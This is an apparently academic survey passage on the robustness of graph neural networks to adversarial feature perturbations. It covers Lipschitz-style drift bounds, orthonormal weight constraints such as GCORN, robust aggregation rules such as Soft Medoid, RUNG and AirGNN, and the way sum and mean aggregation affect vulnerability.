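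A layer of a graph network first aggregates, then applies its weight matrix, then applies the ReLU. Let $\Delta^{(k)}$ hold the drifts of all nodes after layer $k$, and measure its size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If $M$ is the matrix of aggregation coefficients, then

$$\|\Delta^{(k)}\| \le \|M\|\,\|W^{(k)}\|\,\|\Delta^{(k-1)}\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\Delta^{(L)}\| \le \|M\|^L \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W^{(k)}\|\Big)\,\|\delta\| .$$

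With the standard GCN coefficients, $\|M\|$ is at most 1, as Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*. Aggregation then cannot increase the total drift, so any growth comes from the weight matrices. GIN instead uses a plain sum over a node and its neighbours. For this sum, $\|M\|$ is 3.17 in the four-node graph, so two layers can increase the total drift tenfold even if the weight matrices leave all lengths unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) derives similar limits for sums and means in graphs with weighted edges, provided the edge weights stay within a fixed range.

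### The worst case for one victim

A limit on the total drift is of little use for a single victim, since most of the drift may occur elsewhere. With mean aggregation, the same argument works node by node. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|\Delta_j^{(k)}\| \le \|W^{(k)}\| \sum_i M_{ji}\,\|\Delta_i^{(k-1)}\|, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \|\Delta_j^{(L)}\| \le \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W^{(k)}\|\Big) \sum_i [M^L]_{ji}\,\|\delta_i\| .$$

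This limit also uses the influence weights, but it doesn't assume anything about how the ReLUs switch. Suppose the two weight matrices both have norm 3. Together they could enlarge a difference by a factor of 9, but node $a$ has an influence weight of 0.1875 on $v$, so an edit to $a$ can move $v$'s representation by at most 0.1875 × 9 ≈ 1.69 per unit of perturbation. If the network added the vectors instead of averaging them, the number of two-step walks between $a$ and $v$, which is 2, would replace the influence weight, and the limit would rise to 2 × 9 = 18.

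The limit is guaranteed to hold, but it can be far too high. It is calculated as if every layer received the drift in exactly the direction that the layer stretches most. For example, one layer might triple the first entry of a vector and divide the second by 3, and the next layer might do the reverse. Both layers have norm 3, so the limit is 9, but without a ReLU the two layers together leave the vector unchanged. In the two-unit network that outputs the absolute value of its feature, the limit is 2 and the true value is 1. Brau and colleagues call the product of layer constants "overly pessimistic" for trained networks in general.

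Attention puts no fixed limit on how much a perturbation can grow, because the drift from changed attention coefficients increases with the differences between the clean messages. Brau and colleagues describe the same problem in transformers, where the attention weights also depend on the input. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) point out that a finite limit does exist if the features stay within a bounded range, but it may be very large.

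### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues turn the drift limit into a statement about probability. They define the vulnerability of a network $f$ as the chance that a perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ moves the output by more than a chosen amount $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f] = \mathbb{P}\big[\,\|f(G, \tilde X) - f(G, X)\| > \sigma\,\big].$$

The network has expected robustness at level $\gamma$ if this chance is at most $\gamma$. For a GCN under feature attacks, they prove that one may take

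$$\gamma = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\; \hat w_G \prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W^{(k)}\|_\infty .$$

The norm with the subscript $\infty$ is another measure of how far a matrix can enlarge a vector. Abbahaddou and colleagues compute the factor $\hat w_G$ from the graph by adding up the walks that start at each node, weighted by the GCN's coefficients, and taking the largest total. The proof limits the drift at every node, as above, and then applies Markov's inequality, under which the chance that a nonnegative quantity exceeds $\sigma$ is at most its average divided by $\sigma$.

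The last step adds less than it seems to, because the theorem is really a worst-case limit on drift written as a probability. The drift limit holds for every perturbation within the budget, and $\gamma$ is that limit divided by $\sigma$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the drift can never exceed $\sigma$, so the true probability that it does is 0. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the theorem is trivial because no probability exceeds 1. Having a worst-case limit helps the theory, since an attacker chooses a perturbation instead of drawing one at random.

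Abbahaddou and colleagues also conclude that feature attacks have more effect in dense graphs, because a perturbation can travel along more walks. The formula only partly supports this. In a graph where all nodes have the same number of neighbours, the coefficients shrink as the number of walks grows, and $\hat w_G$ equals 1 at any density. Under plain averaging it is always 1. The factor also assumes that the attacker can edit every node. For an attacker with a few nodes, extra neighbours usually dilute the edit, which fits the low success rates that Ngo and colleagues measured on well-connected victims.

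Their result for GIN replaces $\epsilon\,\hat w_G$ with $B L D + \epsilon$, where $B$ limits the size of the features and $D$ is the largest number of neighbours. This expression stays large even when the attacker changes nothing, so it can't describe how drift depends on a small budget. Applying the node-by-node argument to sums gives $\epsilon\,(1+D)^L$, which shrinks with the budget, though it grows quickly with depth.

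To measure vulnerability, Abbahaddou and colleagues draw 100 random perturbations per graph and count how often the output moves by more than $\sigma$. They argue that low vulnerability implies robustness to worst-case attacks, because the worst perturbations belong to the set from which they sample. But if only one perturbation in a million succeeds, random sampling will almost never find it, and an attacker who can compute it will still succeed every time. With 1,433 features, a random direction typically has only about 1/38 of its length along the direction an attacker would choose. Their tests on whole-graph classification suggest that the difference between random and chosen perturbations matters. GCORN, their more robust version of the GCN, had nearly the same sampled vulnerability as two comparison models, yet under a gradient attack it was 7 to 9 points more accurate than a GCN.

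### Keeping the weight matrices near orthonormal

GCORN (Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network) keeps the product of weight norms small by making each weight matrix nearly orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix preserves the length of the vectors it multiplies, so its spectral norm is 1. If both matrices in the four-node example had norm 1 instead of 3, an edit to $a$ could move $v$ by at most 0.1875 times the size of the edit.

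During training, GCORN replaces each weight matrix $W$ with a nearby orthonormal one before using it. Starting from $\hat W_0 = W$, scaled down if necessary, the simplest version repeats

$$\hat W_{k+1} = \hat W_k\Big(I + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(I - \hat W_k^{\top}\hat W_k\big)\Big).$$

Each step changes every stretching factor $s$ of the matrix to $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, so a few steps are usually enough. Because the procedure is differentiable, ordinary training can backpropagate through it to adjust the original weights. The amount of computation depends on the width of the layers, not on the size of the graph.

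The closest alternative is Parseval regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss when $W^{\top}W$ differs from the identity matrix. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty is the same as one step of the procedure above. But training balances the penalty against the classification loss, so it may settle on matrices further from orthonormal.

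Abbahaddou and colleagues tested two-layer networks on four citation graphs and CS, a graph of computer scientists linked by joint papers. They rescaled the features to make them continuous, so these attacks could do more than add or delete words. The table gives accuracy in percent under a gradient attack and Nettack. They ran Nettack against 40 nodes that the network had classified correctly.

| Graph | Gradient: GCN | Gradient: Parseval | Gradient: GCORN | Nettack: GCN | Nettack: Parseval | Nettack: GCORN |
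|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| Citeseer | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 77.5 |
| PubMed | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| CS | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 55.8 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

On Cora, under the gradient attack, GCORN was 17 points more accurate than the GCN, and Parseval regularisation was 14.5 points more accurate. The similar gains from two different ways of controlling the weights are better evidence for the theory than GCORN's narrow lead over Parseval regularisation. The benefit nearly disappeared on OGBN-Arxiv, where the gradient attack did little damage even without a defence. In a separate test with GIN, orthonormal weights raised accuracy on Citeseer under the gradient attack from 44.1 to 58.3 percent.

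Without an attack, the constraint lowered accuracy on Cora only slightly, from 79.2 percent for the GCN to 78.8 percent for GCORN. Training took 4.8 seconds instead of 2.8. A more precise version of the procedure raised clean accuracy to 80.8 percent but took 10.9 seconds. The thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) also presents GCORN, alongside a method that corrects a network's predictions after training.

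### Starting weights and training time

If the size of the final weights matters, then so may the choices that lead to them. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, trace the weight norms back to the random weights with which training begins. They assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most $\beta$ times as fast as the distance from the solution $W_*$ that training approaches. With a learning rate $\eta$, one epoch then gives

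$$\|W_t\| \le (1 + \eta\beta)\,\|W_{t-1}\| + \eta\beta\,\|W_*\| .$$

They also assume that $\eta\beta$ is at most 1, so the norm can roughly double in each epoch. After $t$ epochs it is at most $2^t\|W_0\| + 2^{t+1}\|W_*\|$. Substituting this bound into each layer's drift limit gives a limit that rises with the size of the starting weights and the number of epochs.

This limit is too large to be useful as a number, because Ennadir and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$. They note that $(1+\eta\beta)^t$ can replace $2^t$ and that this is roughly $1 + t\eta\beta$ for a small learning rate, but the approximation also requires $t\eta\beta$ to be small. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.01, the factor after 300 epochs is 19.8, while the approximation gives 4. A rising upper limit also doesn't show that the weights keep growing. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it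 curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the influence of the starting weights fades with every epoch. Neural networks don't have such a loss, so the starting weights can still affect which solution training reaches.

The experiments support this view better than the formula does. On Cora and Citeseer, accuracy on clean graphs rose during training and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose and then declined. Attacks were more successful when the starting weights had a larger variance, and success rates differed by 5 to 15 percent at some of the larger attack budgets. Larger scaling factors for uniform and orthogonal starting weights had the same effect.

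All of these graph experiments attacked edges, not features. The only test with perturbed inputs used an ordinary neural network on images of handwritten digits. The best and worst starting schemes had similar clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack differed by around 60 percent. Starting weights plausibly matter for feature attacks on graphs too, because the drift passes through the same matrices, but Ennadir and colleagues did not test this.

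### Robustness beyond the training nodes

A network may resist attacks on the nodes whose labels it trained on and still fail on others. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) study this gap in robustness in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*. In image classification, one can find the worst perturbation of each image separately, but in a graph, perturbations at different nodes can add up or cancel out at a shared neighbour. The edit to $b$ that does the most damage at $v$ may help the network classify $c$. Wen and colleagues avoid this joint problem by using an upper limit on the damage at each node.

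If every layer's weight norm is at most $\omega$, the upper bound on the gap contains the factor $\|M\|_\infty^L\,\omega^L$, multiplied by a term that grows with the attacker's budget. $\|M\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute aggregation coefficients at any node. It is 1 for a mean and one more than the largest number of neighbours for a plain sum. For the GCN's coefficients, it is at most the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest number of neighbours. In the four-node graph, a sum therefore contributes a factor of 4 per layer, or 4,096 over six layers, while a mean contributes 1.

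The best way to limit the weights also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. If the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget and training limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, the bound includes a factor equal to the square root of the number of features, which is about 38 on Cora. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights instead removes this factor.

In experiments on six graphs with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Wen and colleagues found smaller gaps when they penalised this sum, and also when they compressed the features to a half or a quarter of their original number. In six-layer networks, normalised aggregation gave smaller gaps than sum aggregation. These results match the theory, but a small gap doesn't show that a network is robust, since a network that does equally badly on training and test nodes has no gap.

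### Drift relative to the margin

A network's robustness depends on how large the drift in its final scores can be relative to the margin, so small weights alone do not make it robust. Dividing the last weight matrix of a GCN by 1,000 makes every drift 1,000 times smaller, but it shrinks every margin by the same factor. The predictions therefore stay the same, and the same attacks succeed.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this ratio to calculate how large a perturbation must be to change a network's prediction. If the scores move by at most $C$ per unit of perturbation, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,C$, so no perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,C)$ can change a prediction with margin $m$. In the four-node example, if $v$ has a margin of 0.6 and both weight matrices have norm 3, an edit to $a$ must have a length of at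 least 0.6/(1.41 × 1.69) = 0.25 to change $v$'s class. Dividing both matrices by 3 reduces the drift limit to 0.1875 and the margin to 0.067, so the safe length is still 0.25. In both cases, the guarantee doesn't cover adding a single word, which has size 1.

The objection applies to some of the evidence for GCORN. One test compared how far the outputs of GCORN and a GCN moved under random perturbations, without dividing by their margins. The vulnerability measure has the same weakness. Suppose an attack changes a two-class margin from 2 to −2. The softmax probability of the true class falls from 0.88 to 0.12. If the scores were 100 times smaller, it would fall only from 0.505 to 0.495. The network predicts the wrong class in both cases, but a measure that counts large movements of the output would count only the first as a successful attack.

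The generalisation bounds already account for the margin. Both the bound from Wen and colleagues and an earlier one that Liang and colleagues improve on divide the weight norms by a required margin, so rescaling a layer leaves the bounds unchanged as long as the required margin scales with it. Liang and colleagues study whole-graph classification and bound the error using how much random changes to the learned weights would alter the output. They improve on the earlier bound by using the number of classes in place of a factor that depends on the width of the hidden layers, which tightens the bound considerably for a wide network with few classes.

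A training method can also reward a large ratio directly. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a small Lipschitz constant may be "certifiable but useless" if training ignores the margin, since its guarantees will be correct but close to zero. They recommend a loss that penalises any training example whose margin is smaller than the drift limit at the chosen budget. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) trained networks with a similar loss. For GCNs, Wen and colleagues derive a loss that subtracts the largest possible change in the margin from the margin itself:

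$$m_j - 2\epsilon\, s\, \|M\|_\infty^L \prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W^{(k)}\| ,$$

where $s$ is the factor for mismatched measures of size, and the norms differ slightly between layers. If the result is positive, no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Rescaling the weights changes both terms equally, so training can't improve the sign of the result in that way. Wen and colleagues did not train with this loss in their main experiments, however. They trained on attacked examples and penalised large weights in the first layer.

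GCORN's orthonormal weight matrices have a fixed scale, so training can't reduce the drift simply by shrinking them. To increase the margin, training has to move the classes' representations further apart. This holds only for the message-passing layers. The networks in the experiments also had a small ordinary network on top, which the theorem doesn't cover and which could enlarge both drift and margins.

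The accuracy figures are stronger evidence because accuracy depends only on which score is largest, and rescaling all scores can't change that. GCORN keeps 71.1 percent accuracy on Cora, compared with 54.1 for a GCN, so the gain must come from something other than smaller scores. Most likely, the constraint reduced the drift more than it reduced the margins. Abbahaddou and colleagues did not report the ratio of drift to margin for individual victims, so this explanation is inferred from the accuracies.

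## The view that the aggregation rule is the weak point

GCORN limits how much the weight matrices can amplify a difference, but it still aggregates messages with a weighted sum. A change to a neighbour's message therefore moves the result in proportion to the size of the change, however large. Researchers who start from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong, see this as a separate weakness. They treat the messages a node receives as a small sample and the attacker's messages as corrupted data points, and they propose an aggregation rule that limits how far a few data points can move the result.

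### One outlier among four messages

Suppose each message in the four-node graph is a single number, and $v$ combines 1.0 from itself, 1.2 from $a$, 0.9 from $b$ and 1.1 from $c$. The table shows what four aggregation rules return when $a$'s message changes.

| Message from $a$ | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (clean) | 4.2 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 9 | 1.05 |
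| 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

Changing $a$ to 9 nearly triples the mean and has no effect on the median. The other three messages add up to 3, so an attacker who wants the mean to equal a target $T$ sets $a$ to $4T - 3$. The same calculation works for every entry of a vector. If messages are unrestricted, one neighbour could move $v$'s average anywhere, including into the target region if this is the last layer. A sum gives the attacker the same freedom. With a maximum, the attacker can reach any value above 1.1 but none below it. The median stays between 0.95 and 1.05 for any value of $a$.

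The breakdown point expresses this difference as a number. It is the smallest fraction of the inputs that an attacker must replace to move the result without limit:

$$\epsilon^* = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X_m} \|t(X) - t(\tilde X_m)\| = \infty\Big\}.$$

Here $t$ is the aggregation rule, $X$ holds the $n$ clean messages, and $\tilde X_m$ is any version with $m$ of them replaced. Replacing one message can move a mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches 0 as the neighbourhood grows. The median of four messages has a breakdown point of 2/4. If $c$ also sends 9, the median becomes 5. For large samples, one half is the highest possible breakdown point for any rule whose result shifts and rotates along with the data.

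A high breakdown point does little to protect a node with few neighbours. Node $a$ receives only its own message and $v$'s, and the median of two numbers is their mean, so one edit can move the median without limit. Editing $a$ alone can therefore make $a$'s representation arbitrarily large after the first layer, but in the second layer $v$ receives only one such message out of four, so its median stays bounded. Editing both $a$ and $b$ corrupts half of $v$'s messages in the first layer, which is enough to move $v$'s median without limit.

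### Perturbations that look like ordinary neighbours

The last row of the table shows the limit of the argument. When $a$ changes from 1.2 to 0.8, the mean and the median both fall from 1.05 to 0.95. No value of $a$ can bring the median lower, so this small edit gives the attacker the full possible effect on it. A message of 0.8 is as close to the other three (0.9, 1.0 and 1.1) as the original 1.2 was, so the four numbers alone give no basis for discounting it.

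The breakdown point assumes an attacker with an unlimited budget, but a feature perturbation always has a limited one. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) acknowledge a similar limit on edge attacks, since a false edge can only add an existing node's message, but they argue that an effective attack will still choose nodes very unlike the victim's real neighbours. In one neighbourhood they attacked with Nettack, false edges supplied about a quarter of the messages and moved the average outside the region spanned by the clean messages.

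An attacker who can change only a few words of a neighbouring paper has less control over that paper's message, which may stay close to the clean one. Robust aggregation should therefore work better against large edits at a few nodes, such as the shift of 10 per altered entry in the InfMax experiments, than against a few word flips.

### Soft Medoid aggregation

Geisler and colleagues wanted a rule with the median's breakdown point that ordinary gradient training could handle. They started from the medoid, the one message with the smallest total distance to all the others, and replaced this all-or-nothing choice with a weighted average. The resulting rule, Soft Medoid, has three steps. It first adds up each message's distances to the others. A softmax then turns these totals into weights, with small totals receiving large weights, and the last step averages the messages with those weights:

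$$D_i = \sum_j \|m_j - m_i\|, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp(-D_i/\tau)}{\sum_q \exp(-D_q/\tau)}, \qquad t(X) = \sum_i s_i\, m_i .$$

The messages $m_i$ are the neighbours' representations after multiplication by the weight matrix. In a GCN, the rule also multiplies each $s_i$ by the usual coefficient for that edge and rescales the result. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more weight central messages get. The rule approaches the medoid as $\tau$ goes to 0 and the mean as $\tau$ grows large.

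With $a$ at 9, the distance totals are 24.0 for $a$ and between 8.2 and 8.4 for the other nodes. At $\tau = 1$, the weight of $a$ is almost zero and the result is 1.01, close to the average of the three clean messages. At $\tau = 10$, $a$ has about 6 percent of the weight and the result is 1.52. For the small edit to 0.8, the result is 0.95 at both temperatures, the same as the mean and the median.

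Geisler and colleagues prove that the breakdown point is about one half at every finite temperature. For example, if the three clean messages coincide and $a$ lies at a distance $p$ from them, the weight of $a$ relative to a clean message is $\exp(-2p/\tau)$. This weight falls much faster than $p$ grows, so an extreme message has almost no effect and the attacker does best with a moderate edit. The most damaging distance in this example is about $0.55\tau$, which moves the result by about $0.055\tau$. A low temperature therefore limits the drift more tightly, but it also discards more of what ordinary neighbours contribute.

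The experiments mainly tested attacks on edges. This is typical of the field, as Abbahaddou notes that most defences for graph networks address structure and few address features. Geisler and colleagues combined Soft Medoid with graph diffusion, a preprocessing step that adds weighted links to nodes several steps away, so that poorly connected nodes have more messages to compare. On Cora ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, Nettack's edge changes failed against 18 percent of the attacked nodes in a GCN and 62 percent in the network with Soft Medoid and diffusion. Training that network took 211 milliseconds per epoch, compared with 7 for a GCN with the same diffusion.

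They also measured robustness with certificates. Their method classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, with high confidence no attack within a certain budget can overturn it. Their score adds up, over all budgets, the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified. The table gives these scores (higher is better) for Cora ML, along with clean accuracy in percent.

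| Network | Edge changes | Feature changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 5.73 | 82.3 |
| GCN with diffusion | 1.98 | 5.80 | 82.5 |
| Diffusion, median | 2.38 | 4.66 | 80.4 |
| Diffusion, medoid | 4.05 | 1.98 | 74.2 |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, $\tau = 1$ | 4.31 | 5.07 | 81.9 |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, $\tau = 0.5$ | 5.07 | 4.15 | 79.6 |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, $\tau = 0.2$ | 5.60 | 2.90 | 76.8 |

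Soft Medoid tripled the score for edge changes and, at the lowest temperature, halved the score for feature changes. The pattern was the same on PubMed. On Citeseer, the two higher-temperature versions did slightly better than a GCN against feature changes, but worse than the diffusion network without Soft Medoid.

A likely reason is that small errors call for a different rule than outliers do. The random alterations behind these certificates affect the features of all nodes, so every message is slightly wrong and none stands out. Averaging four messages with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, while picking one message keeps its full error. However, Geisler and colleagues found a variant that scores higher than the GCN against feature changes, at 7.15. It uses a temperature of 10 and leaves the edge coefficients out of the average, so it is probably close to a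 plain mean over a large neighbourhood. Its score for edge changes was only 1.12.

These scores show that a high breakdown point can make a network less robust to the small, scattered feature changes that many attack budgets allow. They do not cover an attacker who makes one large edit to one neighbour, which is where the breakdown argument is strongest.

### How hard a distant message pulls

Soft Medoid compares every pair of messages, which is slow for nodes with many neighbours. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced a faster alternative, Soft Median, which takes the median of each entry across messages and weights each message by its distance from the resulting vector. Its breakdown point is also about one half.

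In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), Hou, Feng and colleagues tested Soft Median and other defences against edge attacks designed for each network. Soft Median and two defences with quite different architectures, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, did best and had similar accuracy. But as the number of false edges grew, all three became less accurate than an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph.

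Many aggregation rules minimise a total penalty on the distances between the result and the messages. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so each message pulls on the result in proportion to its distance. The median minimises the sum of plain distances, so every message pulls equally hard. Hou and colleagues show that the three defences all use plain distances or approximate them. An extreme message then pulls no harder than an ordinary one, but it can still shift the result, and the effects of several false neighbours add up. In the four-node example, the median is 1.05 when $a$ is 9, compared with 1.0 for the three clean messages alone.

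Their own network, RUNG, uses a penalty that levels off. For a distance $y$ and a threshold $\gamma$, the penalty is

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

The pull is the slope of this curve, $1 - y/\gamma$, which shrinks with distance and reaches zero at $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, a message of 9 has no effect on the estimate in the example, which is 1.0. RUNG applies the penalty to the difference between the two ends of each edge and adds a second penalty that keeps every node near its starting vector. Each layer then takes a weighted average in which an edge whose ends differ by $y$ has weight $\frac{1}{2y} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}$, or zero if $y$ exceeds $\gamma$.

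In a simulation with clean points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8), the estimate based on plain distances drifted toward the outliers as their share grew, while the new estimate stayed near the true centre. Hou and colleagues report that RUNG is also significantly more robust on graphs without losing clean accuracy. But under the levelled penalty, a message within the threshold still pulls on the estimate, and it pulls harder the closer it lies to the other messages. An attacker who knows $\gamma$ therefore has good reason to make small edits that stay well below it.

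A more recent proposal changes the pull in another way. Zhu and Lan (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation*, keep the squared distances of the mean but weight messages above and below the result differently. For a level $q$ between 0 and 1, the expectile $r$ of the messages $x_j$ solves

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(x_j - r) = 0, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } x_j \ge r, \\ 1 - q & \text{if } x_j < r, \end{cases}$$

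if all edges have equal weight. A level of 0.5 gives the mean, and levels near 0 or 1 approach the minimum or maximum. Training chooses one level per layer. The aim is mostly better classification in graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes. Two classes of node may then have neighbours with the same average but a different spread, and an expectile can tell them apart where a mean can't.

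Expectiles have the same breakdown point as the mean, because the pull of a message still grows with its distance from the result. At a level of 0.1, changing $a$ from 1.2 to 9 moves the result only from 0.95 to 1.29. But changing $a$ to −7 moves it to −5.0, while the mean would be −1.0. The level reduces sensitivity on one side and increases it on the other, so an attacker who knows the level can target the more sensitive side. Zhu and Lan report improved robustness to corrupted features, but they tested random noise meant to imitate measurement error, which doesn't target that side.

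### AirGNN and the cost of keeping a node's own features

All of these rules guard against bad neighbours. If the attacker changes the victim node's own features, those features are the outlier and the neighbours are the reliable source. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*. They replaced the features of a random tenth of Cora's nodes with Gaussian noise and measured accuracy separately for the noisy and normal nodes as they added layers.

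The results depended on residual connections, which feed a node's own starting vector back in at later layers. Without them, accuracy on noisy nodes rose greatly with extra layers before eventually falling, but accuracy on normal nodes began to fall after two layers in a GCN. With well-designed residual connections, accuracy on normal nodes kept rising with depth, while accuracy on noisy nodes rose only a little and then fell.

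Liu and colleagues explain the conflict between aggregation and residual connections by treating each as a step toward minimising a penalty. Aggregation reduces the squared differences between linked nodes. This corrects a node whose features differ sharply from its neighbours' features, but too many repetitions make all nodes look alike. A residual connection adds a penalty on the squared distance between a node's current vector and its starting vector. This preserves what distinguishes the node, including any changes an attacker made to its features. One fixed residual weight for the whole graph therefore can't suit both attacked and unattacked nodes.

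Their network, AirGNN, penalises the plain distance from the starting vector instead of its square. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into a starting vector $z_i$. AirGNN then repeats three operations ten times. With the step size used in the experiments, they are

$$y_i = \sum_j \hat M_{ij}\, h_j, \qquad \beta_i = \max\Big(1 - \frac{t}{\|y_i - z_i\|},\, 0\Big), \qquad h_i \leftarrow (1 - \beta_i)\, z_i + \beta_i\, y_i ,$$

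where $\hat M$ holds the GCN's coefficients and $t$ is a threshold that the user sets indirectly. The first operation aggregates. The second compares the aggregate with the node's own starting vector, and the third mixes the two, with less of the starting vector the more they disagree.

Substituting $\beta_i$ into the last formula shows that if the aggregate and the starting vector differ by more than $t$, the new vector lies exactly $t$ away from the aggregate, in the direction of the starting vector. If an attacker changes $v$'s own value from 1.0 to 9, the mean of the four messages becomes 3.05, using plain averages for simplicity. A fixed residual weight of 10 percent would add another 0.595, or 6.67 if the attacker changed the value to 90. With $t = 0.1$, AirGNN adds 0.1 in both cases.

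The cap applies only to the residual, so the first average still contains a quarter of the edit, and only further rounds of averaging with unaffected nodes can dilute it. A small edit can also have a larger effect on AirGNN than on a plain mean. If $v$ changes from 1.0 to 1.15, its value stays within 0.1 of the average before and after the edit, so $\beta_v$ is zero and the first round passes on the full 0.15, while a plain mean would pass on 0.0375. This case is probably uncommon on Cora, where $\beta$ averaged 0.92 even for normal nodes.

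For the adversarial test, Liu and colleagues used Nettack to change up to 80 feature entries at each of 40 test nodes after training. AirGNN was more accurate on these nodes than a GCN, a GAT and two deeper networks with fixed residuals, APPNP and GCNII, and its lead grew with the number of changes. A neural network that does not use the graph was the least accurate, so neighbours help to correct an attacked node. As intended, the residual weights $1 - \beta_i$ were lower for attacked nodes than for normal ones. At 80 changes, they averaged 0.013 for attacked nodes and 0.078 for normal nodes on Cora, and 0.070 and 0.311 on Citeseer.

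The attacker edited those victims' own features. In an indirect attack, by contrast, a residual connection helps the victim by preserving its own clean features against what arrives from its neighbours. AirGNN may still help, since it limits how strongly an edited neighbour renews its edit in each of the ten rounds. In tests with random noise, AirGNN was indeed more accurate than the other networks on the normal nodes as well. Liu and colleagues did not test graphs in which linked nodes mostly differ. In such graphs, a node's features normally differ from its neighbours' features, so AirGNN might discard good features.

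### Sum or mean

Some evidence suggests that the choice between a sum and a mean also matters, although neither resists an outlier of unlimited size. In *PEANUT*, Kohli and Sikdar (2026) attacked trained networks by injecting new nodes and linking them to existing ones with weighted edges. By default, the injected nodes have no features. They collect the features of real nodes in the first layer and send a mixture back in the second. The attack barely affected GraphSAGE, which uses a mean, but severely damaged GIN, which uses a sum. Kohli and Sikdar then swapped the two rules. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, after they added 5 percent more nodes.

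| Network | Cora, mean | Cora, sum | PubMed, mean | PubMed, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 3.1 | 49.3 | 0.8 | 44.9 |
| GIN | 4.7 | 51.7 | 11.3 | 40.0 |

On Cora, replacing GIN's sum with GraphSAGE's mean made it nearly as resilient as GraphSAGE, and replacing GraphSAGE's mean with a sum made it nearly as fragile as GIN. The aggregation rule therefore accounts for most of the difference in resilience between the two models under this attack.

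This result may not carry over to feature perturbations, because the attack injects nodes and edits no existing features. If every node combined the same number of messages $n$, a network that sums messages could exactly reproduce one that averages them by dividing its weights by $n$, and would have the same drift and margins. The two rules differ when the number or total weight of the messages varies. Injection causes this variation by adding edges, whereas feature edits leave the edges unchanged. The added edges enlarge a sum, but a mean divides by the new total.

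GraphSAGE's resilience also depended on the injected nodes' features. When Kohli and Sikdar used random positive features, drawn uniformly and scaled to a normal length, its accuracy on Cora fell by 54.5 points. Features drawn from a normal distribution lowered it by only 3.2 points, and features copied from real papers by 8.6. This is probably because uniform positive vectors point in roughly the same direction, so averaging reinforces their effect, while normally distributed ones largely cancel out.

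*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) ranked the rules in the opposite order. Its solver searched for any change within a budget that would alter a prediction. When the solver could change edges, networks with mean aggregation were more vulnerable than the other types. The two studies tested different attacks, since the first spread weighted edges across the whole graph and this one looked for the few changes that would most damage individual predictions. The solver also tested feature changes on networks with mean aggregation, using graphs built from Amazon and Yelp data. Changing a single attribute caused a wrong prediction in up to 75.8 percent of cases. One of the Amazon attributes is username length, which an attacker can easily change.

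## The view that an attack redirects the path of hidden states

AirGNN repeats the same update ten times and feeds each node's starting vector back in at every round. The effect of one round is a poor guide to where such a sequence ends. Some researchers therefore treat a graph neural network as a dynamical system, whose state changes over time under a given rule, and say that an attack sends the state along a different path. In this work, a time step is usually one layer of the network or one epoch of training.

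### Growing and shrinking differences

Two paths of a dynamical system that start close together may separate or merge. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how fast this happens. If the paths start a small distance $\|\delta\|$ apart, their distance after $k$ steps is roughly

$$\|\Delta^{(k)}\| \approx \|\delta\|\, e^{\lambda k} .$$

Differences grow if the exponent is positive and die out if it is negative. They grow in a double pendulum, for example, where a tiny change in the starting angle soon produces a very different motion.

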